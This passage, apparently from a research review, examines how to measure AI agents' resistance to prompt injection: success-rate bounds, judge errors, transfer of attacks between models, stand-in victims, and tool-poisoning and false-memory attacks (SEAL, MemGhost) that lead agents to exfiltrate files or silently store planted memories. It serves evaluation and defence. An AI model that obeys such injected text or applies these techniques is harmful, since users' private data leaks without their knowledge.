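The attacker needs enough tries, because stopping early leaves later successes undiscovered. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off. Stopping at any earlier point would have missed attacks that people went on to find.

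A judge that defines success too narrowly can miss harm. In AgentDojo's travel scenario, the recorded success rate was 0% although agents often did half of what the attacker wanted. If the same judge also provides the attacker's feedback, its errors affect the search too, because the attacker abandons approaches that were working.

The test scenarios need to cover the settings where the agent will be deployed, because robustness in one setting may not extend to another. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. A firm that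 relied only on the coding result would have underestimated the risk of letting the model use a desktop. Similarly, the zero success rate for Opus 5 applies only to the browser scenarios tested. The Decoder also reports a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5 on a more general test by Gray Swan.

The argument needs all five of these assumptions to hold. An evaluator who is 90% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% confident that they all hold. A defence that can't survive a strong test isn't robust. A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness, and better evidence if the attempt was serious. But Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an empirical evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

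### Why one success is stronger evidence

Now suppose the attack works on Dana's actual assistant, and the payroll file arrives in the evaluator's outside mailbox. Concluding that the assistant is vulnerable then requires almost none of the assumptions above. If the attacker is weaker than real adversaries, they would do at least as well. Even if the scenarios are unrepresentative, the attack succeeded in this one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many red-teaming exercises aim only for an "existence proof" of this kind and don't need a success rate.

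Two premises remain: a sound judge and realistic access. The judge matters because an attack wrongly scored as successful proves nothing. AgentDojo's fixed checks confirmed only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that the evaluator model in Hofer and colleagues' tree search classed as successful. When there are no more than a few dozen successes, though, a person can review each one. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

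An evaluation can give the attacker two kinds of access that a real adversary may lack. The first is access to the place where the text is injected. Anyone can send Dana an email, but if the evaluator put the injection in a system file that only her firm can edit, its success doesn't show that a stranger could do the same. The second is access to information that helps the attacker find the text, such as the agent's hidden reasoning. Most adversaries can't read that reasoning, so they might take longer to find the same attack, but the text would work just as well for anyone who came across it and sent it.

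A successful attack on a stand-in for the target proves only that the stand-in can be broken. The evaluator has to run the same attack on the target before drawing firm conclusions about it, which takes little work compared with the search for the attack.

### Upper and lower bounds

Dziemian and colleagues describe the Gray Swan competition's success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That reading might seem safe if a success counts for more than a failure.

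Their reason is that participants knew far more than a normal attacker would. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection, knew the exact action they had to trigger, and could see which tools the agent had used so far. The stranger who writes to Dana knows none of this. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. All of this should have made attacks more likely to succeed than in real use.

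Other features of the competition lowered the rates. The 464 participants varied in skill, and the rate averages over all their attempts, including first guesses and dead ends. For an attack to count as a success, most scenarios required concealment as well as the harmful action. Sending Dana's payroll file to a stranger does harm even if the assistant's summary mentions it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attacks that triggered the action also met the conditions on the final message.

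Whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario matters even more. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the competition, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Someone deciding whether to give the model access to sensitive files may care more about the per-scenario rate.

A later attacker also did much better on the competition's own scenarios. Competition participants succeeded in 1.0% of their attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues used PIMiner, the attacker that keeps written notes, to break the same model in 42.9% of 21 scenarios held out of the attacker's training, with about ten tries on each. Ten tries that each succeed 1% of the time would break at most 10% of scenarios on average. The comparison is rough because 21 scenarios is a small set and competition participants spread their attempts unevenly.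 Even so, a gap this large makes it unlikely that the competition measured the highest success rate an attacker could reach.

The claim makes sense if the participants' skill and effort stay fixed and only their knowledge changes. Taking information away from the same people should lower their success rate, or at least not raise it. But better attackers with the same information could do better, which gives

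α(less knowledge, same attackers) ≤ α(full knowledge, same attackers) ≤ α(full knowledge, best attackers).

The competition estimates the middle term, which is an upper bound on the left-hand term and a lower bound on the right-hand one. A real adversary with less knowledge but more skill or patience could have a higher or lower success rate. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments, because participants' effort was uneven. Damianakis and Psounis, whose attacker has similar advantages, make the more careful claim that their figures neither estimate real-world risk nor set an upper limit on what other kinds of attackers could achieve.

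For most tests with a proxy attacker, the measured success rate is best read as a lower bound. If the judge produces few false successes, the rate shows what at least one attacker could do under the stated conditions, and a better attacker could only raise it. The true maximum can be much higher. Damianakis and Psounis ran two versions of their attacker on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One tried every technique in the catalogue and broke 42.9% of scenarios. The other repeatedly rewrote a single strong template and broke 68.2%. Together they broke 70.6%. Climbing the Hill, a rival method that trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% with equal compute, about twice the rate of the version that tried every technique.

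### Using the rate to compare agents

The measured success rate may rank agents correctly even if its absolute level means little, and this is probably the best reason to report it. If the evaluator tests two agents with the same scenarios, attacker, budget and judge, many of the errors affect both. An attacker that is too weak lowers both rates, and one with unrealistic knowledge raises both. A correct ranking can still help a firm choose between two email assistants, because the firm mainly needs to know which is harder to attack.

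There is good evidence for this view. In the Gray Swan competition, the ranking of the models stayed largely the same throughout. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of people, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. Damianakis and Psounis provide another check by running several very different attackers against the same two models.

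| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 4.1% | 2.5 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 6.2% | 7 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one template | 68.2% | 6.2% | 11 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% | 11 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 5.2% | 16 |

Haiku 5.5 was harder for every attacker to break, although its tests used a smaller sample of scenarios and gave some attackers more tries. The order looks reliable, but the ratio varies from 2.5 to 16 depending on the attacker, which is a reason for caution about claims that one model is some multiple safer than another. For example, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark that calls OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times as likely to be successfully attacked as Claude Opus 5, based on attack success rates of 20.0% and 2.0%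 within 15 attempts. Opus 5 may well be more robust, but the factor of ten is specific to that set of attacks and the limit of 15 attempts.

The case also depends on what "identical conditions" means. An evaluator can give both agents the same attack texts, or give both the same attacker and let it adapt to each. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google use the Gray Swan benchmark in the first way, replaying a fixed set of attacks from the competition. Those attacks were developed against particular earlier models, so they may work better on one agent than another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition itself. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models, its attack success rate was 45%, lower than the 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

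Replayed attacks can also leak into training. The competition's organisers gave each participating lab the complete attack data for its own models, to help make them more robust. A lab that trained on those texts could score well on a replay by overfitting to them. Chouldechova and colleagues use this kind of contamination to show that running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. They argue that it isn't necessary either, since a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French to measure the same thing. By the same reasoning, an attacker that writes different injections for agents A and B, with equal resources for each, may give a fairer comparison than using the same list of texts on both.

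The attack success rate can also be low because the agent isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues found Google's small Gemma 3 4B more resistant than Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at ordinary tasks, and they suspect that this explains part of the difference. Evaluators can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it. Damianakis and Psounis did this 50 times per scenario and used the share of scenarios in which the agent completed the task at least once as a rough upper limit for the success rate. If an agent can't find and attach the payroll file when Dana asks for it, its failure to do so for a stranger is little evidence that it resists attacks.

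### Testing whether a fix helped

Comparing one agent before and after a fix avoids some of these problems, because the model and the tasks can stay the same, but the old attacks were built for the old version. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed each once with a defence in place. On the 351 scenarios that all three of their chosen defences support, the share that still worked was 7.7% with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. These are large drops, but the attacker had no chance to adapt, so the researchers treat the figures as lower bounds on attack success. The defences also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, so some of the protection may come from the agent doing less.

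A defence can also lower the success rate while leaving most of the weaknesses in place. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another automated attacker, ASPIRE, which counts distinct vulnerabilities as well as successes. Of three defences, PIGuard reduced the success rate most, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. An attacker who knows one of the remaining weaknesses can use it repeatedly.

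A fix for known attacks sometimes makes an agent worse at resisting others. In an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also cited by Damianakis and Psounis, researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training data. Most of these attacks followed one of two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training data then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

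## Whether attacks found on one model work on another

Suppose the vendor of Dana's assistant lets outsiders send only a few dozen messages a day. An evaluator can let the attacker practise on an open model, keep the injections that work there, and send only those to the assistant. The result depends on how often injections that work on the open model also work on the assistant, and on whether any of the discarded ones would have worked on it.

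The idea of practising on a substitute comes from research on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that an image altered slightly to fool one network often fooled another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used this to attack commercial classifiers. The researchers sent images to a classifier, trained a substitute on its answers, and altered images to fool the substitute. Those altered images also fooled the original. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that altered images easily made other networks give a wrong label, but rarely the particular wrong label the attacker wanted, unless the researchers built the images on several networks at once. Prompt injection is closer to getting a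 particular label, because the attacker usually needs the agent to take one particular action.

### The transfer rate and the attacks it leaves out

Write *S* for success on the stand-in and *T* for success on the target. The transfer rate is then P(*T* | *S*), the chance that an attack which beat the stand-in also beats the target unchanged. The success rate on the target for the whole pool of attacks is

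P(*T*) = P(*S*) × P(*T* | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*T* | not *S*).

The first term covers attacks that succeed on both the stand-in and the target. The second covers attacks that fail on the stand-in but would succeed on the target. An evaluator who replays only the attacks that succeeded on the stand-in measures the first term but learns nothing about the second.

Here is an invented example. The evaluator tries 1,000 injections on the open model, and 100 succeed. Of these 100, 5 also beat Dana's assistant, so the transfer rate is 5%. Of the 900 that failed on the open model, 18 (2%) would have beaten the assistant as well. So

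P(*T*) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.005 + 0.018 = 0.023.

Replaying the injections that beat the open model finds 5 of the 23 that work on the assistant, or 22%. Practising on the open model did help, since an injection that beat it was 2.5 times as likely to beat the assistant as one that didn't. But the injections that failed on the open model outnumber those that beat it nine to one, so they include most of the attacks that work on the assistant.

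The evaluator can estimate the second term by also sending the assistant a random sample of the failures. A sample of 100 would contain two working injections on average, but would have about a 12% chance of containing none.

A transfer rate is informative only when compared with the success rate of all attacks in the pool against the target. If success on the stand-in had no bearing on success on the target, the two rates would be about the same. A transfer rate of 50% is impressive if the target resists 98% of all attacks, but it means little if half of them succeed.

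Chance also lowers the transfer rate. Suppose each of the 100 successful attacks works on only half of its runs. If the evaluator replayed each one once on an exact copy of the open model, only about 50 would succeed, giving a transfer rate of about 50%. It therefore helps to rerun the attacks on the open model and compare their success rate there with their success rate on the target.

The formula describes a fixed pool of attacks, but an adaptive attacker writes new ones in response to the stand-in, so it may never write an injection that would work on the target.

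### The Gray Swan transfer experiment

After the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested how well its attacks transferred between models. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on 15 models: the 13 from the competition, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 with its reasoning switched off. Four of the models can't read images, so they were tested only on the 2,449 attacks that don't require image input.

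The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten.

| Model the attacks first beat | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

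Attacks that broke the most robust model worked on almost all the others, while attacks that broke a weak model mostly worked on other weak models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks are enough for weaker models but fail against a model trained to resist them.

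The last row is the most worrying for an evaluator. An evaluator who developed attacks on Qwen3 VL and replayed the successful ones on Opus 4.5 would have measured a success rate of 0%, yet people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that break Opus 4.5 but fail on Qwen3 VL can explain only part of this gap, because the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on Qwen3 VL at least 44% of the time. A likely explanation for the rest is that people attacking Qwen3 VL had little reason to write attacks that work on both models when easier ones worked.

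These transfer rates may be inflated because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. An attack listed under Opus 4.5 may have started out as an attack on a weaker model, in which case we would expect it to work on that model.

The attacks also aren't independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. This group of attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 could therefore represent far fewer than 44 ideas. Even if they were independent, a rate based on 44 attacks would be uncertain by around plus or minus 15 percentage points.

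Attacks often failed when rerun on the source model, the one they had originally succeeded against. The researchers ran each attack once per model, including the source model. At least half of the attacks found on the Claude and GPT models worked again on their source model, and the rates were similar for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. These rerun rates make the 44% to 81% success rates of Opus 4.5 attacks on other models more striking, because some of those attacks may have worked about as reliably on other models as on Opus 4.5 itself.

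Each target's average success rate depends on the mix of attacks. Attacks in the full set succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, or about 67 times. The 44 attacks originally found on Opus 4.5 make up less than 2% of the set, but if at least half of them worked again, they account for at least about a third of those successes. Most of the other attacks were found on models that are easier to break, including 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 315 on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

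The same issue affects comparisons with the two added models, because none of the attacks were developed against them. Only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 344 of the attacks had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 had worked again, about 37% of the others would still have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the newer model does seem better at resisting this set. The comparison doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do against attackers who had practised on it.

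### Attacks optimised on a small open model

Hofer and colleagues studied transfer with GCG, the gradient-based attack. They optimised 30 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) on Qwen3-4B, placing half before and half after a plain statement of the attacker's goal. Most of the resulting text is meaningless to a human. They then ran the finished attacks unchanged on seven other models.

The transfer test used 20 AgentDojo scenarios in which the attack had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. It ran four separately optimised attacks on each scenario, six times each. Some attacks were optimised for a single scenario and others for a range of tasks.

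| Model | Optimised for one scenario | Optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

A transfer rate needs to be compared with the attacks' success rate on their own source, which the first row shows. Attacks optimised for many tasks worked 47.5% of the time on their own source and 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, so they kept about three quarters of their success rate. Attacks optimised for one scenario kept about 40% of theirs.

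Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the main barrier to transferring attacks outside the Qwen family. Model size can't explain the drop in success, because attacks still succeeded in about a quarter of runs on Qwen3-235B, which is nearly 60 times as large as the source model.

The experiment is limited because it used a single source model and tested only GCG. The researchers note that optimising on several models at once could produce attacks that transfer better, as it did for image classifiers. They ran their tree search, which produces readable injections, directly on GPT-5 instead of testing the ones it had found on Qwen3-4B. Those injections might have transferred badly too, because GPT-5 mostly ignored the generic claims of authority that worked on Qwen3-4B.

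### Agent studies that found more transfer

Two other studies of agents found that attacks carried over to models from different developers. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* writes a short suffix for a fixed message that contains the attacker's goal. The researchers trained suffixes against GPT-5 nano on five banking scenarios, with at most 260 queries per suffix, and then used them on other models. They chose the five scenarios where training had worked best.

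One test used the same attacker goal across 16 banking tasks. The other used eight scenarios from all four AgentDojo domains, with varied goals.

| Target | Same goal, 16 banking tasks | Eight scenarios from four domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

Success against Gemini 2.5 Flash depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. Suffixes trained on the same source succeeded 1.7% of the time in one test and 55.8% in the other. The second test had only eight scenarios, so one or two unusually easy ones can shift the average a lot. In that test, the agent also completed only 6.7% of user tasks, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user might well have noticed a problem.

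Whether attacks transfer also depends on the attack method. The same study tested another method, RL-Hammer, which also trained on GPT-5 nano but with 114 banking tasks and a budget of 3,900 queries. Its attacks always failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash in both tests. On GPT-4o mini, they succeeded about half as often as the suffixes.

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tool poisoning, in which the attacker supplies one of the agent's tools and writes its description. The attacker describes the malicious tool as a fix for a problem, such as garbled text or conflicting information. In one version, the attacker also plants a short piece of corrupted text in content the agent will read. The attacker optimises this text to make the agent mention the problem in its reasoning, so that calling the tool looks like a sensible next step.

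The researchers optimised the attack on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed the attacker knew the general kind of task and the available tools, but not the user's exact request or the model behind the agent. The corrupted-text version succeeded in 75% of runs on Qwen and about 90% on Llama. It also had relatively high success rates on a broad range of other models, and remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The version based on conflicting information transferred less well to other models.

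These results are evidence against a general rule that attacks on small open models fail on leading ones. But the attacker in SEAL has more control than the stranger who emails Dana, because SEAL's attacker provides the tool as well as the planted text. SEAL also counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the malicious tool, whereas Dana's assistant has to find the right file and send it to the right address.

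### Transfer of jailbreaks between chat models

Some of the highest transfer rates come from experiments on jailbreaking chat models. These experiments involve no tools and no user task to hijack, so the rates are only indirect evidence about agents.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) searched for made-up conversations that lead up to a harmful request. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 5, where 4 meant nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 meant a full guide. The researchers took the 40 attacks that scored 5 on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and replayed them word for word on five closed models.

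| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The headline rates count scores of 4 or 5 as successes, but each of the 40 attacks had to score 5 on the source model to be selected. If attacks must also score 5 on the target, the transfer rate to GPT-5 falls from 70% to 17.5%. Both figures are informative, since a response that scores 4 is still seriously harmful, but only the 17.5% figure matches the definition of transfer used here. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the same model the attacks were selected for beating, and any quirks in its scoring would have affected both the selection and the results.

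Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also replayed attacks between four open models. The table below lists the models from least to most robust, based on their average results against five attack methods, and gives the share of replayed attacks that scored 4 or 5.

| Source | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
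| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Much as in the Gray Swan experiment, attacks usually carried over well to less robust models and badly to more robust ones, whatever the models' sizes. Attacks from Llama 3.1 70B worked only 8% of the time on gpt-oss-20B, which is less than a third its size, while attacks from gpt-oss-20B worked 70% of the time on Llama. Model family also seems to matter. Attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked better on gpt-oss-20B than on the less robust Llama model, and gpt-oss-20B was the best source of attacks on gpt-oss-120B.

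Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained lower rates on closed models in *JailBound*. They optimised jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. In one search, they looked for highly effective attacks that small changes barely affected. In the other, they favoured attacks where a small change could switch the model between a safe and an unsafe response. Attacks from the second search were generally weaker on the models they were optimised for, but transferred better to every target.

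| Target | Effective and stable attacks | Attacks sensitive to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7% | 68.5% |

An evaluator who keeps only the attacks with the highest success rate on the stand-in may therefore discard some that would do better on the target. Wu and colleagues didn't test why this happened. In their results, attacks also didn't work consistently more often on models from the same family as the source model. Qwen2.5-7B is a smaller version of the source model, but attacks worked on it about as often as on Mistral 7B, which is from a different family.

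### Why the studies disagree

Hofer and colleagues measured success rates under 2% on GPT-5, while Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues measured 70%. The two groups tested different attacks on different kinds of system, and several of these differences shift the success rate in the same direction.

GCG searches for whatever tokens work on one particular model, so its results probably depend on details that other model families don't share. A made-up conversation or a plausible tool description works through its meaning, which any capable model can follow. Text that is close to nonsense can sometimes transfer too. One such suffix from *Learning to Inject* worked in 70 of 949 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 on GPT-4o mini, but only two on GPT-5 nano.

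Jailbreaks and injections also differ in what counts as success. Many different harmful answers can make a jailbreak successful, while an injection in AgentDojo usually has to produce a specific tool call with the right details. An attack that works less well on a new model may still get a harmful answer from a chatbot, but it fails if an agent sends the wrong file or asks the user a question. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also had to trigger specific actions, and they transferred very well.

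Those attacks had the advantage of being developed on robust models. The suffixes in *Learning to Inject* came from GPT-5 nano, on which AgentDojo's standard attack templates succeeded less than 2% of the time, and most of the targets were easier to attack. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed their attacks on closed models using the most robust of their four open models. Hofer and colleagues went in the opposite direction and took attacks from a 4-billion-parameter model to some of the most robust models available at the time. These results are relevant to choosing a stand-in, but they compare existing models that differ in many ways, so they don't prove that robustness itself makes the difference.

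Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that attacks optimised on a more resistant model generalise better, which would explain why their attacks carried over well from Qwen to Llama models but less well in the other direction. Their attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.5, which is an exception to the broader pattern because both source models were small and fairly easy to attack.

Selection raises many of the published transfer rates. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed only top-scoring attacks, and *Learning to Inject* started from the scenarios where training had gone best. Hofer and colleagues also left out scenarios where the attack had failed on the source model, but their rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were under 2%. This selection makes their negative result more convincing, at least for GCG attacks from a single small model.

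Finally, some targets are easy to attack, so a high success rate on them may owe little to optimising the attack on another model. Wu and colleagues report that their unoptimised starting prompts worked 35.4% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B, about half to two thirds of the success rate of the optimised attacks they transferred to it.

The baseline for *Learning to Inject* is less clear, because the main text and the appendix describe different fixed messages in front of the suffix. The appendix shows a message that appears to come from the user. AgentDojo's standard template of that kind, without a suffix, succeeded in 20% to 24% of scenarios on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main text describes a plain instruction, which succeeded in at most 4% on the same models. If the experiments used the appendix's message, it may account for a large part of the apparent transfer, including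 most or all of the 20.0% on GPT-4.1 nano.

The same problem affects the comparison between Qwen and Llama in SEAL. A basic version of the attack, with no optimised text, succeeded in about 8% of runs on Qwen2.5-7B and 73% on Llama 3.1 8B. An attack carried over from Qwen to Llama could therefore have looked successful even if the optimisation contributed little.

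## Choosing the stand-in victim

Most of the transfer experiments changed only the model. Dana's assistant also has a harness, filters and a mail server, and its vendor keeps updating it. A stand-in can differ from the assistant in any of these parts or in version, and each difference can make the assistant look safer or weaker than it is.

### Five ways to differ from the target

The stand-in may be vulnerable to different attacks than the real target. If it complies with messages that claim authority, as Qwen3-4B often did, the attacker may never try the ordinary-looking supplier's notice that would have worked on Dana's assistant.

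The harness determines how an outsider's words reach the model. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, through several channels. Attacks in a shared group chat succeeded every time on all five models, while attacks by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. This was partly because OpenClaw passed group messages to the model as if the user had written them, but marked emails as tool output. The attacks were also worded differently on the two channels, which may explain some of the gap. A stand-in that pastes emails in next to Dana's own request could follow instructions that the real assistant would treat as data.

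Defences are easy to leave out of the stand-in. If the sandbox lacks the firm's mail filter, the measured success rate is too high, because the filter would stop many of the attacks. But the attacker also had no chance to learn to get past the filter. If the evaluator replays the attacks on the real system and they fail, the assistant will look safer than it would against an attacker that had practised with the filter in place.

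The environment includes the tools and the data behind them. A real mail server might reject the payroll file as too large, and the assistant might then give up or ask Dana what to do. If a simulated server always returns "sent", the test won't show either response. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked simulated tools against 50 recorded interactions with Lark, a workplace app, and found that tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes and formats.

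Differences between the sandbox and the production system can cause large errors even when the stand-in is the same model as the real victim. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 continue real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. The prediction for one form of cheating was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the production system. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The study covers misbehaviour without an attacker, but a proxy attacker practising in a sandbox depends on the same kind of simulation.

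Simulation doesn't always distort results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) ran 320 tasks with both simulated and real tools, and the rate at which models falsely claimed to have used a tool differed by only 2.2 percentage points. That finding doesn't extend to injection attacks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than simpler benchmarks of similar risks.

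Finally, the target may change after the test. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a vendor can alter a model's weights, system prompt or filters without changing its name. They examined 69,600 observations of the configuration label that OpenAI attaches to its responses, covering six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, was stable enough to tie a security claim to. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread. If the vendor updates Dana's assistant a week after the test, the success rate describes the earlier version.

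A stand-in can also be out of date when it is built. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) used a rule-based imitation of a language model that reads security logs, with weaknesses based on earlier research on prompt injection. The imitation predicted that blunt orders to ignore previous instructions would work 92% of the time, but they never worked on GPT-4o mini.

### From the deployed system to a small open model

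| Stand-in | What it costs | Conclusions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system | Slow runs, usage limits, test accounts and some risk of real harm | The agent can be broken, and this attacker breaks it at a given rate on the date of the test |
| The same model version in a sandbox | Copying the harness and tools, usually with the vendor's help | One version of the agent is harder to attack than another; a rough success rate, once the evaluator has checked the sandbox against live runs |
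| A model from the same family | API fees, or hardware for an open model | Certain attacks are worth trying on the target |
| Another strong model | API fees for thousands of runs | Certain attacks are worth trying, including on several possible targets |
| A small open model | Very little | The attack software works, and one method beats another on that model |

The evaluator can test the deployed system without putting Dana's files at risk by opening another account with the same vendor and filling it with invented mail. Zhao and colleagues similarly ran OpenClaw on a rented server, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a limited balance.

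Even on a live system, the evaluator has to attack with only the access an outsider would have. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that automatically review and repair code on GitHub. One attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the agent when the attack came from an outsider's account. Sending Dana's assistant test emails from inside the firm would be the same mistake as testing from the owner's account.

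A sandbox running the same model version removes one of the five differences. OpenAI's simulator for Atlas is an example, and OpenAI also knows its own system prompt and filters. An outside evaluator usually has to guess these and can't be certain of the model version either.

The last three options in the table replace the model. If the evaluator has to choose between unrelated models, the more robust one is probably better, since attacks that beat robust models have tended to transfer better, though the attacker will need more attempts for each success. A small open model is still useful for finding bugs in the attack software before paying for anything else.

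### MemGhost's shadow agent

An evaluator who can't get the target's model can still copy the way the agent works. MemGhost, the attack system in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, targets personal agents that keep a memory between sessions, and it practises on a purpose-built "shadow agent". The attacker sends one email, which has to make the agent store a false memory without mentioning it, then act on it in a later session. In Dana's case, the false memory might be that her accountant has a new address.

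The attacker can't query the real agent or see how it responds, so all the practice takes place on the shadow agent. The researchers decided against using AgentDojo because it has no persistent memory. Their shadow agent is a small Python program that keeps the parts of the target's structure that matter to this attack:

- It has a simulated workspace with files for the agent's memory, identity, user profile and standing instructions. The model can change these only by calling file tools.
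- The inbox contains the hostile email and some harmless ones. The model has to list the messages and then open the ones it wants, so it never sees the attack unless it goes looking for mail.
- The agent can run because the user asks about their email, or unattended on a schedule. A filter then works out which parts of its output the user would see.

After each run, the program compares the workspace with its original state, and a judge model scores the stored memory and the visible reply. The researchers used these scores to train a small attacker model. They varied the shadow agent's model, system prompt and task during training so that the attacker wouldn't learn the quirks of one set-up.

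They then tested the attacker on real agent software with 56 cases it had not trained on. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved all three aims.

| Real agent | Model | Running unattended | Answering the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
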